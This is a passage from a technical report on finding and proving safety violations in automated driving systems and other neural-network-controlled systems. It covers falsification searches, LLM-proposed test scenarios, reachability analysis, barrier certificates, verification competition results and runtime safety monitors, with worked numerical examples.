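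The probability of a violation can depend heavily on whether the detector's misses are independent. Suppose the detector in the example car misses the vehicle in front in 10% of images, and 11 misses in a row cause a violation. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses any particular 11 images in a row is $0.1^{11}$, or one in 100 billion. If the detector has an 80% chance of missing the vehicle again after each miss, the chance is $0.1 \times 0.8^{10}$, or about 1%.

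## Searching for violations when each run is expensive

Falsification is a search for a scenario in which the system violates its requirement. It aims to find one in far fewer runs than random sampling, which could take months of simulation. A developer can start fixing a car from a single violation, without knowing how often violations occur.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe falsification as a minimisation problem. If $\rho(u)$ is the margin of the run in scenario $u$, the tester looks for

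$$\min_u \rho(u)$$

and can stop at the first negative value, because any negative margin is a violation.

### Using the margin to choose the next run

Suppose the example car takes one second to react when the vehicle in front brakes, and then brakes at 5 m/s². Both vehicles start at the same speed, 15 m apart. The tester can vary the starting speed and how hard the front vehicle brakes. The tester starts with a mild scenario, changes one value at a time, and keeps each change only if it lowers the margin.

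| Run | Speed (m/s) | Front vehicle's braking (m/s²) | Smallest gap (m) | Margin (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | Starting point |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 3.3 | 1.8 | Keep the harder braking |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 4.7 | 3.2 | Go back to 10 m/s |
| 4 | 11 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Keep the higher speed |
| 5 | 11 | 7 | 0.5 | −1.0 | Violation found |

With only a yes-or-no verdict, the first four runs would all have counted as passes, so the tester would have had no reason to prefer 11 m/s to 9 m/s, and the search would have been no better than guessing.

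Following the margin can also lead the search away from a violation. The car that waits for a vehicle 30 m away but pulls out in front of one 40 m away has a large margin at 30 m, and moving the other vehicle closer takes the search further from the violation. The margin can also stay the same across many different inputs. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested requirements on a simulated car's gear changes, the margin stayed at fixed levels such as 0.5 because gears are whole numbers.

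Requirements that combine different units cause another problem. Suppose a car must stay below both a speed limit and an engine-speed limit, and a run comes within 20 km/h of the first and 500 rpm of the second. The margin is the smaller number, 20, so a search that tries to reduce it will ignore engine speed, even if the engine-speed limit is easier to break.

### Evolutionary search and surrogate models

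Changing one value at a time becomes slow when a scenario has dozens of values. A genetic algorithm, the most common kind of evolutionary search, keeps a population of scenarios. It selects those with the lowest margins, combines values from pairs of them, makes small random changes and runs the resulting scenarios. In the example, a scenario at 11 m/s with braking of 6 m/s² has a margin of 0.5 m, and one at 9 m/s with braking of 8 m/s² has a margin of 1.5 m. The cars collide in a scenario that combines the speed from the first with the braking from the second, so the smallest gap is zero and the margin is −1.5 m.

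Li and colleagues point out that this is only a heuristic. Combining two dangerous scenarios may produce a harmless one, and the search is not guaranteed to find the most dangerous scenario. A search that rewards low margins can also return many crashes that the tested car did not cause. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents reported by the search tool AV-Fuzzer, in which other vehicles were responsible for 151.

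A genetic algorithm uses earlier runs only through the scenarios that survive in its population, whereas a surrogate model uses all of them. A surrogate is a fast approximation of the simulator, fitted to the margins measured so far, that predicts the margin of a scenario nobody has run. Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017), in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. They used the prediction and its uncertainty to calculate the probability that the margin is negative for each of many candidate scenarios. They then picked one at random, favouring those more likely to be violations, ran it, and fitted the model again.

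This rule favors scenarios where the predicted margin is small or the prediction is uncertain. Suppose the model predicts a margin of 0.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m for one scenario, and a margin of 3 m with a standard deviation of 3 m for another that is unlike any run so far. Each has about a 16% chance of a violation, so the search is equally likely to try either.

Silvetti and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with an automatic transmission. For one requirement, which limits the car's speed over the first ten seconds if its engine speed stays low, the method needed 8.5 runs on average to find a violation. The best of three methods in S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, needed 43.1. On an easier requirement, the new method needed 4.4 runs against 5.2. On the harder requirement, the new method took longer overall, about nine seconds against five, because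 fitting the model takes time and each simulation was so quick. If each run took five minutes, the simulations would take about 43 minutes with the new method and about three and a half hours with the best S-TaLiRo method.

When a requirement joins several conditions with "and", a separate model can be fitted to each condition. In an artificial example, this cut the average number of evaluations from 55 to 17. With a single model for the whole requirement, the search kept returning to a region where one condition's smooth margin came fairly close to zero without crossing it.

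### Language models that propose scenarios

Genetic algorithms and surrogate models have to learn from runs that pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster. In September 2026 Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published LLM-Falsifier, which uses a large language model to propose each run. The prompt contains the requirement as a formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the results of the last ten runs, including the moment that determined each run's margin and the values at that moment.

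In the main example, a car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The search chooses seven accelerator values, spread over 50 seconds, and three brake values. Full throttle for the first three accelerator values and none afterwards nearly breaks the limit, with a top speed of 119.6 in the first 20 seconds and a margin of 0.42. Full throttle throughout breaks it, with a margin of −0.21. The language model proposed a violating input on its first attempt in all ten searches.

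The names in the prompt seem to matter. A smaller model that received only numbered inputs and margins needed 25.2 runs on average and failed in one search out of ten. When the prompt also contained the formula and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", the model succeeded every time, in 1.4 runs on average. The benchmarks have been public for years, so descriptions of them may also have been in the models' training data.

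Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared their method with the tools in a 2025 competition, on 21 requirements for five simulated systems. They ranked the tools by how many of ten searches succeeded, then by the average number of runs. The language model came first on 14 requirements, including two ties, and on six of those it found a violation in the first run in all ten searches. The results were uneven, as the table shows.

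| Requirement | Language model (up to 100 runs) | Best competition tool (up to 1,500 runs) | Random inputs (up to 1,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays within 120 for 20 seconds | 10 of 10 searches, 1.0 run | 10 of 10, 4.8 runs | 0 of 10 |
| One of the gear-change requirements | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 8.7 runs | 1 of 10, 923 runs |
| A requirement on a neural-network controller | 1 of 10, 97 runs | 10 of 10, 2.0 runs | 10 of 10, 38.6 runs |
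| One of the requirements on a line of cars chasing each other | 10 of 10, 17.1 runs | 10 of 10, 31.4 runs | 10 of 10, 28.5 runs |

Language models did best where ordinary knowledge suggests an extreme input, and did badly where the margin was flat or the names gave little help. The main experiments used GPT-5 mini, a small model that was well behind the leading ones by September 2026. Larger models generally did better in the comparison, so these results probably understate what the method can do now. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per proposal on the car benchmark, which is acceptable if each run takes five minutes. None of the benchmarks includes a camera, and LLM-Falsifier has not yet been shown to find the images on which an obstacle detector fails.

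### Analysing the detector separately

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, far too many to search by running the car. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, reduce the problem by dividing it. They analyse the image classifier on its own and run the whole system only on the errors that might matter:

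1. Replace the classifier with an imaginary one that is always right, and find the scenarios in which the car meets its requirement.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and do the same.
3. Keep the scenarios that pass with the perfect classifier and fail with the useless one. Dreossi and colleagues call these the region of uncertainty.
4. Generate images that belong to those scenarios and find the ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
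5. Run the whole system, with the real classifier, on those cases.

They tried this on a simulated emergency braking system approaching a stationary vehicle, at up to 40 mph and from up to 60 m away. Radar measured distances below 30 m. Beyond that, the system relied on a camera and AlexNet, an image classifier. They described each image by three numbers: the vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. Using 1,000 images spread evenly over these values, they approximately mapped AlexNet's errors. AlexNet often missed vehicles in the middle of the road but recognised them in either lane.

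Some of these errors caused collisions and others were harmless. At 25 mph, the car crashed when it started 40 m away, with a margin of −24.60, but stopped in time from 45 m, with a margin of 7.67. In a third scenario, at 27 mph and 45 m, the car crashed when the vehicle ahead was in the middle of the road. Moving that vehicle to one side let AlexNet recognise it, and the margin rose from −23.86 to 9.09. A second classifier, Inception-v3, made an isolated error on a vehicle less than 5 m away, but this had no effect because the system uses only radar at that distance.

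Analyzing the classifier separately saved many runs, but Dreossi and colleagues still had to run the system to distinguish the dangerous errors from the harmless ones, as one would expect from Sharifi and colleagues' claim.

The third step assumes that if a car is safe with a classifier that is always right and with one that is always wrong, it will be safe with anything in between. This may not be true. A planner might respond safely to a vehicle the classifier never detects, because the radar takes over in time, and still react badly to one the classifier detects only intermittently. Dreossi and colleagues allow testers to skip the always-wrong classifier and examine every scenario that passes with the perfect one. That avoids the assumption but leaves a larger region to search.

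### Searching for the hazard boundary

Falsification can stop at the first violation, but Sharifi and colleagues wanted to find the hazard boundary, the border between combinations of scenario and detector behaviour that lead to violations and combinations that do not. They intended it for a safety monitor, a program that watches the detector while the car drives and triggers a fallback, such as stopping on the shoulder, when the situation approaches the boundary. The monitor needs many different points along the boundary, so a single violation would be of little use.

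MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope) searches over scenarios and detector outputs together. Seven values describe a scenario. The search also generates detector outputs, which replace the real detector's output in the Pylot driving system. These can include up to two objects, each with 11 values: a label, the times at which the object appears and disappears, and the four edges of its box at each of those times. Between those times the box moves in a straight line, because objects jumped around unrealistically in early trials, when the algorithm chose every box separately. A complete input has 29 values.

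An input is near the boundary if the proportion of violations among similar inputs is close to a chosen threshold $p_{th}$, which was 10% in the experiments. The search estimates that proportion from the neighbouring inputs it has already simulated. If $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper limits of the confidence interval, the boundary-seeking score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max\left(|U-p_{th}|,\;|L-p_{th}|\right)}{\max\left(p_{th},\;1-p_{th}\right)}.$$

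Lower scores are better. With 3 violations among 20 neighbours, the interval is about 5% to 36% and the score is $0.26/0.9 = 0.29$. With 30 among 200, the interval narrows to about 11% to 21% and the score falls to 0.12. The estimated proportion is 15% in both cases, so the score improves with confidence as well as closeness.

An ordinary genetic algorithm would treat all 29 values as one individual. MLCSHE uses cooperative co-evolution, in which scenarios and sequences of detector outputs form separate populations that the algorithm scores together:

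1. Create ten random scenarios and ten random output sequences, and simulate all 100 pairs.
2. Calculate the boundary score of every pair simulated so far.
3. Give each scenario, and each output sequence, the best score of any pair that contains it.
4. Choose up to three representatives of each population: the best member, plus random members that differ enough from it and from each other.
5. Breed new scenarios from the better scenarios and new output sequences from the better sequences, and keep the representatives.
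6. Pair every scenario with the representative output sequences, and every output sequence with the representative scenarios. Simulate the new pairs and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

With ten members in each population and three representatives, step 6 needs at most 51 runs, whereas running every pair would take 100. But with fewer runs, a scenario that is dangerous only with one unusual detector error may never be paired with that error and may drop out.

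Sharifi and colleagues compared MLCSHE with a genetic algorithm and with random search, all running Pylot in the CARLA simulator. They repeated each method ten times, with each search limited to 1,300 runs. The experiments took more than 1,800 hours of computing. They counted the boundary cases that each method found, meaning inputs that scored below a closeness threshold and were farther apart than a distinctness threshold. The table gives the averages for a distinctness threshold of 0.1.

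| Closeness threshold | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.15 | 5.1 | 82.8 | 247.5 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

At a closeness threshold of 0.1, MLCSHE found two and a half times as many boundary cases as the genetic algorithm. It also found more when the cases had to differ more from each other, with 17.9 to the genetic algorithm's 8.0 at a distinctness threshold of 0.3. The two were about equal at a closeness threshold of 0.05, and the genetic algorithm did better at 0.03, where MLCSHE found none.

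The score helps to explain this pattern. At 95% confidence, a score below 0.1 takes a few dozen simulated neighbours. A score below 0.03 requires an interval within 2.7 percentage points of the 10% threshold, which takes roughly 470 neighbours, more than a third of the 1,300-run budget. Only a method that spends many runs in one small area can achieve it. A score below 0.01 takes about 4,300 neighbours, so no method could have reached it within the budget. Sharifi and colleagues likewise suggest that the genetic algorithm is better at exploiting one region, and consider the few cases it found too concentrated to support a monitor.

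For a monitor, variety probably matters more than precision. But nobody knows how long the true boundary is, so 166.8 cases could cover most of it or very little. MLCSHE was still finding new cases when its budget ran out, which suggests much of the boundary was still unexplored. The experiment also covers only one driving system in city traffic. Sharifi and colleagues tuned MLCSHE's settings on two mathematical test problems and took the genetic algorithm's settings from the literature, because tuning either method on the driving system would have taken too many simulations.

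### Detector outputs that no detector would produce

Because MLCSHE generates the detector's outputs itself, it may explore errors that no real detector makes. For example, it could report a pedestrian moving across an empty road for the whole drive. If the car brakes or swerves for this nonexistent pedestrian and causes a violation, a critic could object that the violation is not evidence about the car people will use.

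Sharifi and colleagues reply that they want a boundary that applies to any present or future detector, so that developers can retrain theirs without repeating the search. Some of the outputs may be "unfeasible-in-practice" for a given detector, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones. If the detector never produces them, the car never reaches that part of the boundary, so they do no harm. The researchers also argue that the violations are real even when engineers cannot interpret them, because the driving system was running in the simulator when they occurred.

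The reply works for a monitor, where an entry that never matches anything does little harm beyond wasting the runs spent finding it. It works less well for a tester who wants to know whether a particular car with a particular detector violates its requirement, because the tester would also have to show that the detector can produce those outputs in that scenario, as Dreossi and colleagues do by running the real classifier. Impossible outputs can also shift the boundary. If half the neighbours of an input could never occur, the proportion of violations among its neighbours may differ considerably from the proportion a real detector would cause.

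The opposite problem, missing errors that real detectors make, may be more serious. Because MLCSHE uses two objects that move in straight lines, it cannot represent a vehicle that disappears from the detector's output and reappears several times. Such gaps were a likely cause of collisions in Lambertenghi and colleagues' tests on a full-size car, and a monitor built from MLCSHE's results might not recognise these gaps.

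### Calculating the hardest fair test

Li and colleagues (2025) chose difficult tests by calculation. Each scenario contains a single conflict, in which the tested car has to cross or join the path of a vehicle that has priority while another vehicle stands still just beyond the crossing point. The car can wait or go first. Li and colleagues used the car's acceleration and braking to calculate the closest positions of the other two vehicles at which going first is still safe.

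Suppose the car is 20 m from the crossing point, travelling at 5 m/s, and can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s². It reaches the crossing point after 2.6 seconds, at 10.2 m/s, and then needs 10.5 m to stop. If the other vehicle approaches at a speed limit of 15 m/s, it must be at least 39 m away at the start. The car can only just go first safely when the approaching vehicle is 39 m away and the stationary one is 10.5 m past the crossing point. If either is closer, the car should wait, which it can do because it needs only 2.5 m to stop from 5 m/s. The car therefore always has a safe option, so a collision cannot be blamed on an impossible test.

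Li and colleagues ran tests around these critical distances on their eight autopilots in four situations: merging, changing lanes, crossing intersections with yield signs, and crossing intersections with traffic lights. Every autopilot sometimes went first when it should have waited. At intersections with yield signs, seven made this mistake in 47.5% to 71.5% of tests, and the eighth, LMDrive, could not handle the intersection at all. Because the tests cluster around the hardest decisions, these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary driving.

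Five of the eight autopilots were not "rational", because they failed some tests that were easier than ones they had passed. Four of them crashed in these easier tests. Apollo did too when changing lanes, and it also waited needlessly in 12.7% of the merging tests. The calculation becomes much harder when several vehicles interact, but it is a good way to find failures that the car could have avoided.

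### When a search finds no violation

Silvetti and colleagues define a system as safe if no input has a negative margin. A search that finds no such input does not show that none exists, and Dreossi and colleagues say that their kind of search cannot be expected to prove a complex system correct.

If a search finds no violation in $n$ runs, the upper limit of $3/n$ on the probability of violation does not apply, because the runs are not independent draws from real traffic.

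The results for LLM-Falsifier show how misleading failed searches can be. On the neural-network controller, nine of its ten searches used all 100 runs without finding a violation, although random search found one every time, after 39 runs on average. On the car's speed requirement, ten random searches of 1,500 runs each found no violation, but the language model found one at once by pressing the accelerator. The 15,000 random runs support an upper limit of about 0.02% on the probability of a violation, but only for inputs drawn at random, and real drivers hold the accelerator down far more often than random inputs do.

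Sometimes a search cannot find a violation because of how the tester described the inputs. Silvetti and colleagues give an example in which a violation occurs only if a signal stays low until 0.51 seconds and is high from 0.55 seconds. A search that can change the signal only every tenth of a second cannot produce this input. They therefore let the search choose when the signal changes as well as its values. To keep the number of variables small, the search starts with constant inputs and adds changes gradually.

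Requirements that apply only under certain conditions can waste runs in a similar way. One requirement limited a car's speed only while its engine speed was below 3,000 rpm, so a run at higher engine speeds passed automatically. With an earlier search method, 43% of the inputs met the condition. Silvetti and colleagues raised this to 87% by first learning which inputs met it. A tester who reports a search that found no violations should therefore state how many runs met the requirement's condition.

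The lowest margin that the search reached is also worth reporting. If it is 0.1 m, the car came close to a violation and more runs are probably worthwhile. A lowest margin of 5 m or more is more reassuring, unless the car switches suddenly between waiting and going. Testers can check the search by planting a known fault, such as making the detector ignore vehicles of one colour, and counting the runs it takes to find a violation. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find other faults is very weak evidence that there are none.

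## Proving or predicting violations without running the system

Unlike a search, a mathematical proof can cover every scenario in a stated set. If engineers can obtain one, Sharifi and colleagues' claim that violations can be determined only by running the system is too strong.

### Following a whole set of states

Reachability analysis is a common way to obtain such a proof. It computes a set containing every state that a mathematical model of the system could reach, then checks whether the set includes any state the safety requirement forbids.

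Suppose the example car is approaching a stationary vehicle, and a small neural network uses the gap and the car's speed to choose how hard to brake. For simplicity, suppose the network has learned to brake at half the car's speed, so that at 10 m/s it brakes at 5 m/s². The model of the car's motion advances in one-second steps, each time subtracting the speed from the gap and the braking from the speed. The car must stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle for four seconds.

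1. Choose the starting states: speeds from 8 to 10 m/s and gaps from 30 to 32 m.
2. Bound the network's output over those states. A program does this by working out the smallest and largest value each neuron could produce, layer by layer. Here the braking lies between 4 and 5 m/s².
3. Move the whole set forward. The highest possible speed comes from the fastest car with the weakest braking, $10 - 4 = 6$ m/s, and the lowest from the slowest car with the hardest braking, $8 - 5 = 3$ m/s.
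4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until four seconds have passed, treating any negative speed as zero because the car does not reverse.
5. Check whether any gap in the sets is below 1.5 m.

| Time (s) | Possible speeds (m/s) | Possible gaps (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 10 | 30 to 32 |
| 1 | 3 to 6 | 20 to 24 |
| 2 | 0 to 4.5 | 14 to 21 |
| 3 | 0 to 4.5 | 9.5 to 21 |
| 4 | 0 to 4.5 | 5 to 21 |

The gap never falls below 5 m, so the modelled car meets its requirement from all of the infinitely many starting states, even though it has not been run from any of them.

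### A safe car that the analysis cannot prove safe

If the starting gap is 25 to 27 m instead, the same calculation gives a smallest gap of 0 m after four seconds, so the proof fails even though the modelled car is safe. From the worst starting state, a 25 m gap at 10 m/s, the car's speed halves every second and the gap shrinks to 15, 10, 7.5 and then 6.25 m.

The proof fails because the calculation pairs the speed of a fast car with the braking of a slow one, a combination the network never produces. After one second the car's true speed is between 4 and 5 m/s, but the computed range is 3 to 6 m/s. This excess is called over-approximation, and it grows with each step.

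Splitting the starting set helps. If the program analyses speeds of 8 to 9 m/s and 9 to 10 m/s separately, the smallest gaps are 5 m and 3.1 m, and both halves pass. A program can also track the relationship between speed and braking instead of reducing each to a range. That would remove the excess in this example, but it requires a lot of computation for a large network over many steps.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each set of starting states one of three verdicts. The verdict is "satisfying" if the lowest margin that the computed sets allow is at least zero, "violating" if the highest is negative, and "unknown" otherwise. A "violating" verdict shows, without a run, that the model breaks its requirement from every starting state in the set.

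An "unknown" verdict has two possible causes. The set may contain both safe and unsafe starting states, in which case no single verdict would be right and the program has to divide the set. Alternatively, every state in the set may be safe, as in the 25 m example, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. Counting unknown sets as violations would therefore overstate the danger.

### Barrier certificates

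A barrier certificate proves safety without computing the reachable states step by step. It is a function of the state that separates the starting states from the forbidden ones and that the system can never carry across the dividing value. For a gap $d$ and speed $v$, the braking example has a simple one:

$$q = d - 2v.$$

In one step, the gap becomes $d - v$ and the speed becomes $v/2$, so $q$ stays the same: $(d - v) - 2(v/2) = d - 2v$. A car that starts at least 25 m away at no more than 10 m/s has $q \ge 5$. Any state with a gap below 1.5 m has $q$ below 1.5, so the car can never reach one. Repeating the steps in the table could not prove this, because the upper limit on the speed stays at 4.5 m/s and the computed gap eventually reaches zero.

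The proof also holds for an imperfect network. If the network always brakes at 0.45 times the speed or harder, then $d - v/0.45$ never decreases. It starts at 2.8 or more, which is still above 1.5. This gives engineers a condition on the network's output that guarantees the whole modelled car is safe. They cannot derive such a condition for an obstacle detector that works from pixels.

It is difficult to find a suitable barrier function for a realistic system and to show that the condition holds in every relevant state, which again requires bounds on the network. According to *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025), both barrier functions and reachability analysis scale poorly to controllers that use camera images.

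### What verification tools can handle

Verisig and NNV were early tools for checking a neural network together with the vehicle it controls. NNV passes sets of states through the network and the vehicle model in turn. Verisig rewrites the network as a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous motion with sudden switches, and joins it to the model of the vehicle. An existing program for analysing hybrid systems then checks the combined model.

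*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) tested Verisig on a small racing car that steered through corridors using LiDAR. The car had to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, starting from anywhere in a 20 cm range. Verisig could handle networks with two layers of 128 neurons and about 40 laser rays, while a typical scan had 1,081 rays. The network took only about 10% of the computing time, and the sensor model took most of it. A small change in the car's position can make a ray hit a different wall, and Verisig has to follow each possibility separately.

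Developers now compare such tools at ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 problems with neural-network controllers. The table gives some of the results.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another that slows down | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.1 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
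| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | No result | Not proved |
| The same robot, trained for robustness | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor drone reaching a set height | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | No result | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking within a speed limit | Unknown | No result | No result | Unknown |

In the car-following problem, the required distance is 10 m plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds, and the proof covers the five seconds after the car in front starts to slow. This requirement is close to the example car's safety requirement, and all four tools proved it within seconds. But the network has only five layers of 20 neurons, it receives the true distance and speeds, and the following car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s. A proof for an operational design domain (ODD) would have to cover a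 far wider range of conditions.

The robot results suggest that developers can train a controller to be easier to verify. The second controller learned from whole sets of disturbed inputs instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as the first.

The spacecraft docking problem remains unsolved, although simulations suggest that the controller works. JuliaReach could prove that it works only when the range of starting speeds was halved, and the drone problem required starting ranges 100 times narrower. No network in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons or 12 inputs. The problems were the same as in Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, and a year later the returning tools solved essentially the same ones, though JuliaReach was several times faster on some.

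### Proofs for controllers that use a camera

Automated analysis of a car that steers or brakes from images requires a description of the images its camera could produce in each state. No formula gives this, so researchers train a second network to generate the image from the state and use it in place of the camera.

Earlier versions of this network also took random numbers as input, to make the images more varied. Geng and colleagues removed them because a verifier has to cover every value of those numbers and may include images that the camera never produces. They trained their network to accurately reproduce both the parts of the image that most affect the controller and the action the controller takes in response. On four simulated tasks, including braking in CARLA, the range of possible margins was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with the earlier networks. For balancing a pole on a cart,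 they also divided the starting states more carefully, and the share left "unknown" fell from 21.88% to 8.18% within the same computing time.

With no random input, the network generates exactly one image for each state, so its images don't reflect changes in the light. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) restores some variation by giving the image network an input with a physical meaning, the height of the sun, which ranges from the horizon to directly overhead. A proof then covers every sun height in that range, even if the height changes between one image and the next.

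They applied this to emergency braking for a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s, and a controller sets the braking 20 times a second using a 32-by-32-pixel image and the car's true speed. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. For each cell, they first simulated thousands of starting states and marked the cell as falsified if any led to a collision. Otherwise, they tried to prove that the car always stopped in time by computing forwards which states it could reach from the cell and, where that result was too imprecise, computing backwards which states could lead to a collision.

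| Image network | Proved safe | Falsified | Unresolved | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, from earlier research | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, with the height of the sun | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

This is a large advance on an earlier method, which left 3,868 of the greyscale cells unresolved. Nearly all the unresolved colour cells are ones the program had not yet reached. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

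A third of the cells are unsafe, but most of those collisions are unavoidable. The model's hardest braking is about 7.9 m/s², and from roughly 32% of the grid the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes that hard from the start. The network's mistakes can therefore account for only a small part of the falsified cells.

The more accurate network was harder to verify. The colour results use a simple network that estimates the distance to the obstacle with an average error of 0.38 m. A larger network of a different design had an error of 0.17 m, but in 10 GPU-hours the program could prove 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 for the simple one.

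### Theoretical limits and a drive of a few seconds

Reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) notes that this holds even when ordinary programmed rules control the system. The undecidability therefore does not come from neural networks.

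Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that reachability is undecidable for systems controlled by ReLU networks, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every such system whether it will reach a given state. ReLU networks are a common type in which each neuron outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. The proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer that can only add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another instruction if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever stop. Schilling and Zimmermann built a network with three inputs and six hidden layers that carries out one of the machine's instructions each time it runs. The "vehicle" it controls only passes the network's output back as its next input. An algorithm that could always decide whether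 this system reaches the "stop" state would also decide whether the machine stops, which is impossible.

This construction needs unlimited time and counters that can grow without limit. The emergency-braking proof covers only 238 steps, and the gap and speed stay within known ranges. If the vehicle's motion is piecewise linear, like the network, a program can in principle compute exactly which states are reachable in a fixed number of steps. Ivanov and colleagues note that for many kinds of curved motion the problem is "δ-decidable", which means that an algorithm can answer it to within a small chosen tolerance.

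Even for bounded tasks, the computation may take too long. Schilling and Zimmermann cite a proof that reachability is NP-complete for a single pass through a ReLU network. Checking a proposed violation is fast, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Each neuron is either active or at zero, so a network with 1,000 neurons has up to $2^{1000}$ combinations, and in the worst case an exact method may have to consider a large share of them. Most practical problems are much easier than the worst case, as the competition results show.

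*Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) states that no tool for hybrid systems is both sound (always right) and complete (always reaches an answer). Reachability tools sometimes return "unknown", and so do falsification tools that find no violation.

None of this supports the claim that only running the system can determine a violation, because running it has the same limit. Running a two-counter machine will show that it stops, if it does, but no amount of running can show that it never will. A proof can at least succeed for particular systems, as the barrier certificate did for the braking car.

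### A proof covers a model

Ivanov and colleagues also drove the physical racing car with the controllers they had verified. The car drove safely in about 90% of runs when all the reflective surfaces in the corridor were covered, and it crashed more often when they were uncovered. The proof was correct for a model in which every laser ray returns the true distance to a wall, but in the real corridor some rays bounced off shiny surfaces and returned wrong distances. When the researchers put similar faults into the simulator, the simulated car behaved unsafely too.

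A seemingly minor modelling choice can also reverse a result. In one ARCH-COMP problem, a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds has to bring a pendulum within a range of angles and keep it there. Three of the tools modelled the updates at that interval and proved that the controller meets the requirement. The fourth, immrax, modelled the updates as continuous and found a violation.

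The camera proofs make a larger assumption, that a neural network accurately represents the camera it replaces. Akinwande and colleagues collected about 13,000 frames from one CARLA town and trained their colour image network on part of them. They state that no formal guarantee connects the network to the camera, and they do not claim protection against rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds. The sun's height is the only condition that varies, so the proof does not cover rain or dirt on the lens.

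Simulated runs have the same weakness because they also take place in a model. But a proof covers a whole set of starting states rather than the single one that a run covers.

Researchers can narrow the gap by measuring the physical system. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a proof that uses a model of LiDAR noise learned from a real racing car's scans. In the braking example, testers could measure how hard the physical car brakes in response to real images. If it always brakes at 0.45 times its speed or harder, the barrier certificate still holds, provided the rest of the model is accurate. Testers can check this at single moments, without a near-collision, so it could be quicker and safer than testing whole manoeuvres.

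The proof still relies on samples. It requires a limit that holds for every image the car could meet within the stated conditions, so a low average error between real and generated images is not enough. If the network responded to even one image of a white lorry against a bright sky by braking at 0.2 times the speed, that would contradict the assumption. Testers can find such an image only by collecting data from real cameras.

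### Checking decisions and forecasting violations while driving

A car can also use reachability analysis as it drives. *SanDRA* uses a language model to rank possible actions, such as stopping in the current lane. For each action, it computes the positions the car could reach without touching the predicted positions of other road users or breaking formalised traffic rules. If no such position remains at some step, it rejects the action. If it rejects every action, the car follows a prepared fail-safe path. The computed set is slightly too large, so a planner must still find an actual safe path for an action that passes. The guarantee also depends on the predictions, so it can fail if another driver brakes harder than predicted.

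Where this is too slow or no adequate model exists, a learned monitor can predict the safety margin, much as a surrogate model does to help testers choose their next run. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor, by contrast, checks only the conditions around the car.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, an early monitor that learns to reconstruct camera images from normal driving. When its reconstructions get worse, the car has probably entered unfamiliar conditions. In 72 simulations with conditions such as rain, snow and darkness, SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. Since it detects only unfamiliar images, it could easily miss a violation such as following another car too closely on an ordinary sunny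 street.

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, forecast the safety measure itself. One of their two cases is an aircraft that taxis along a runway, steered by a network that estimates its distance from the centreline from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 5 m of the line, so the measure is

$$y_t = |\text{distance from the centreline}| - 5,$$

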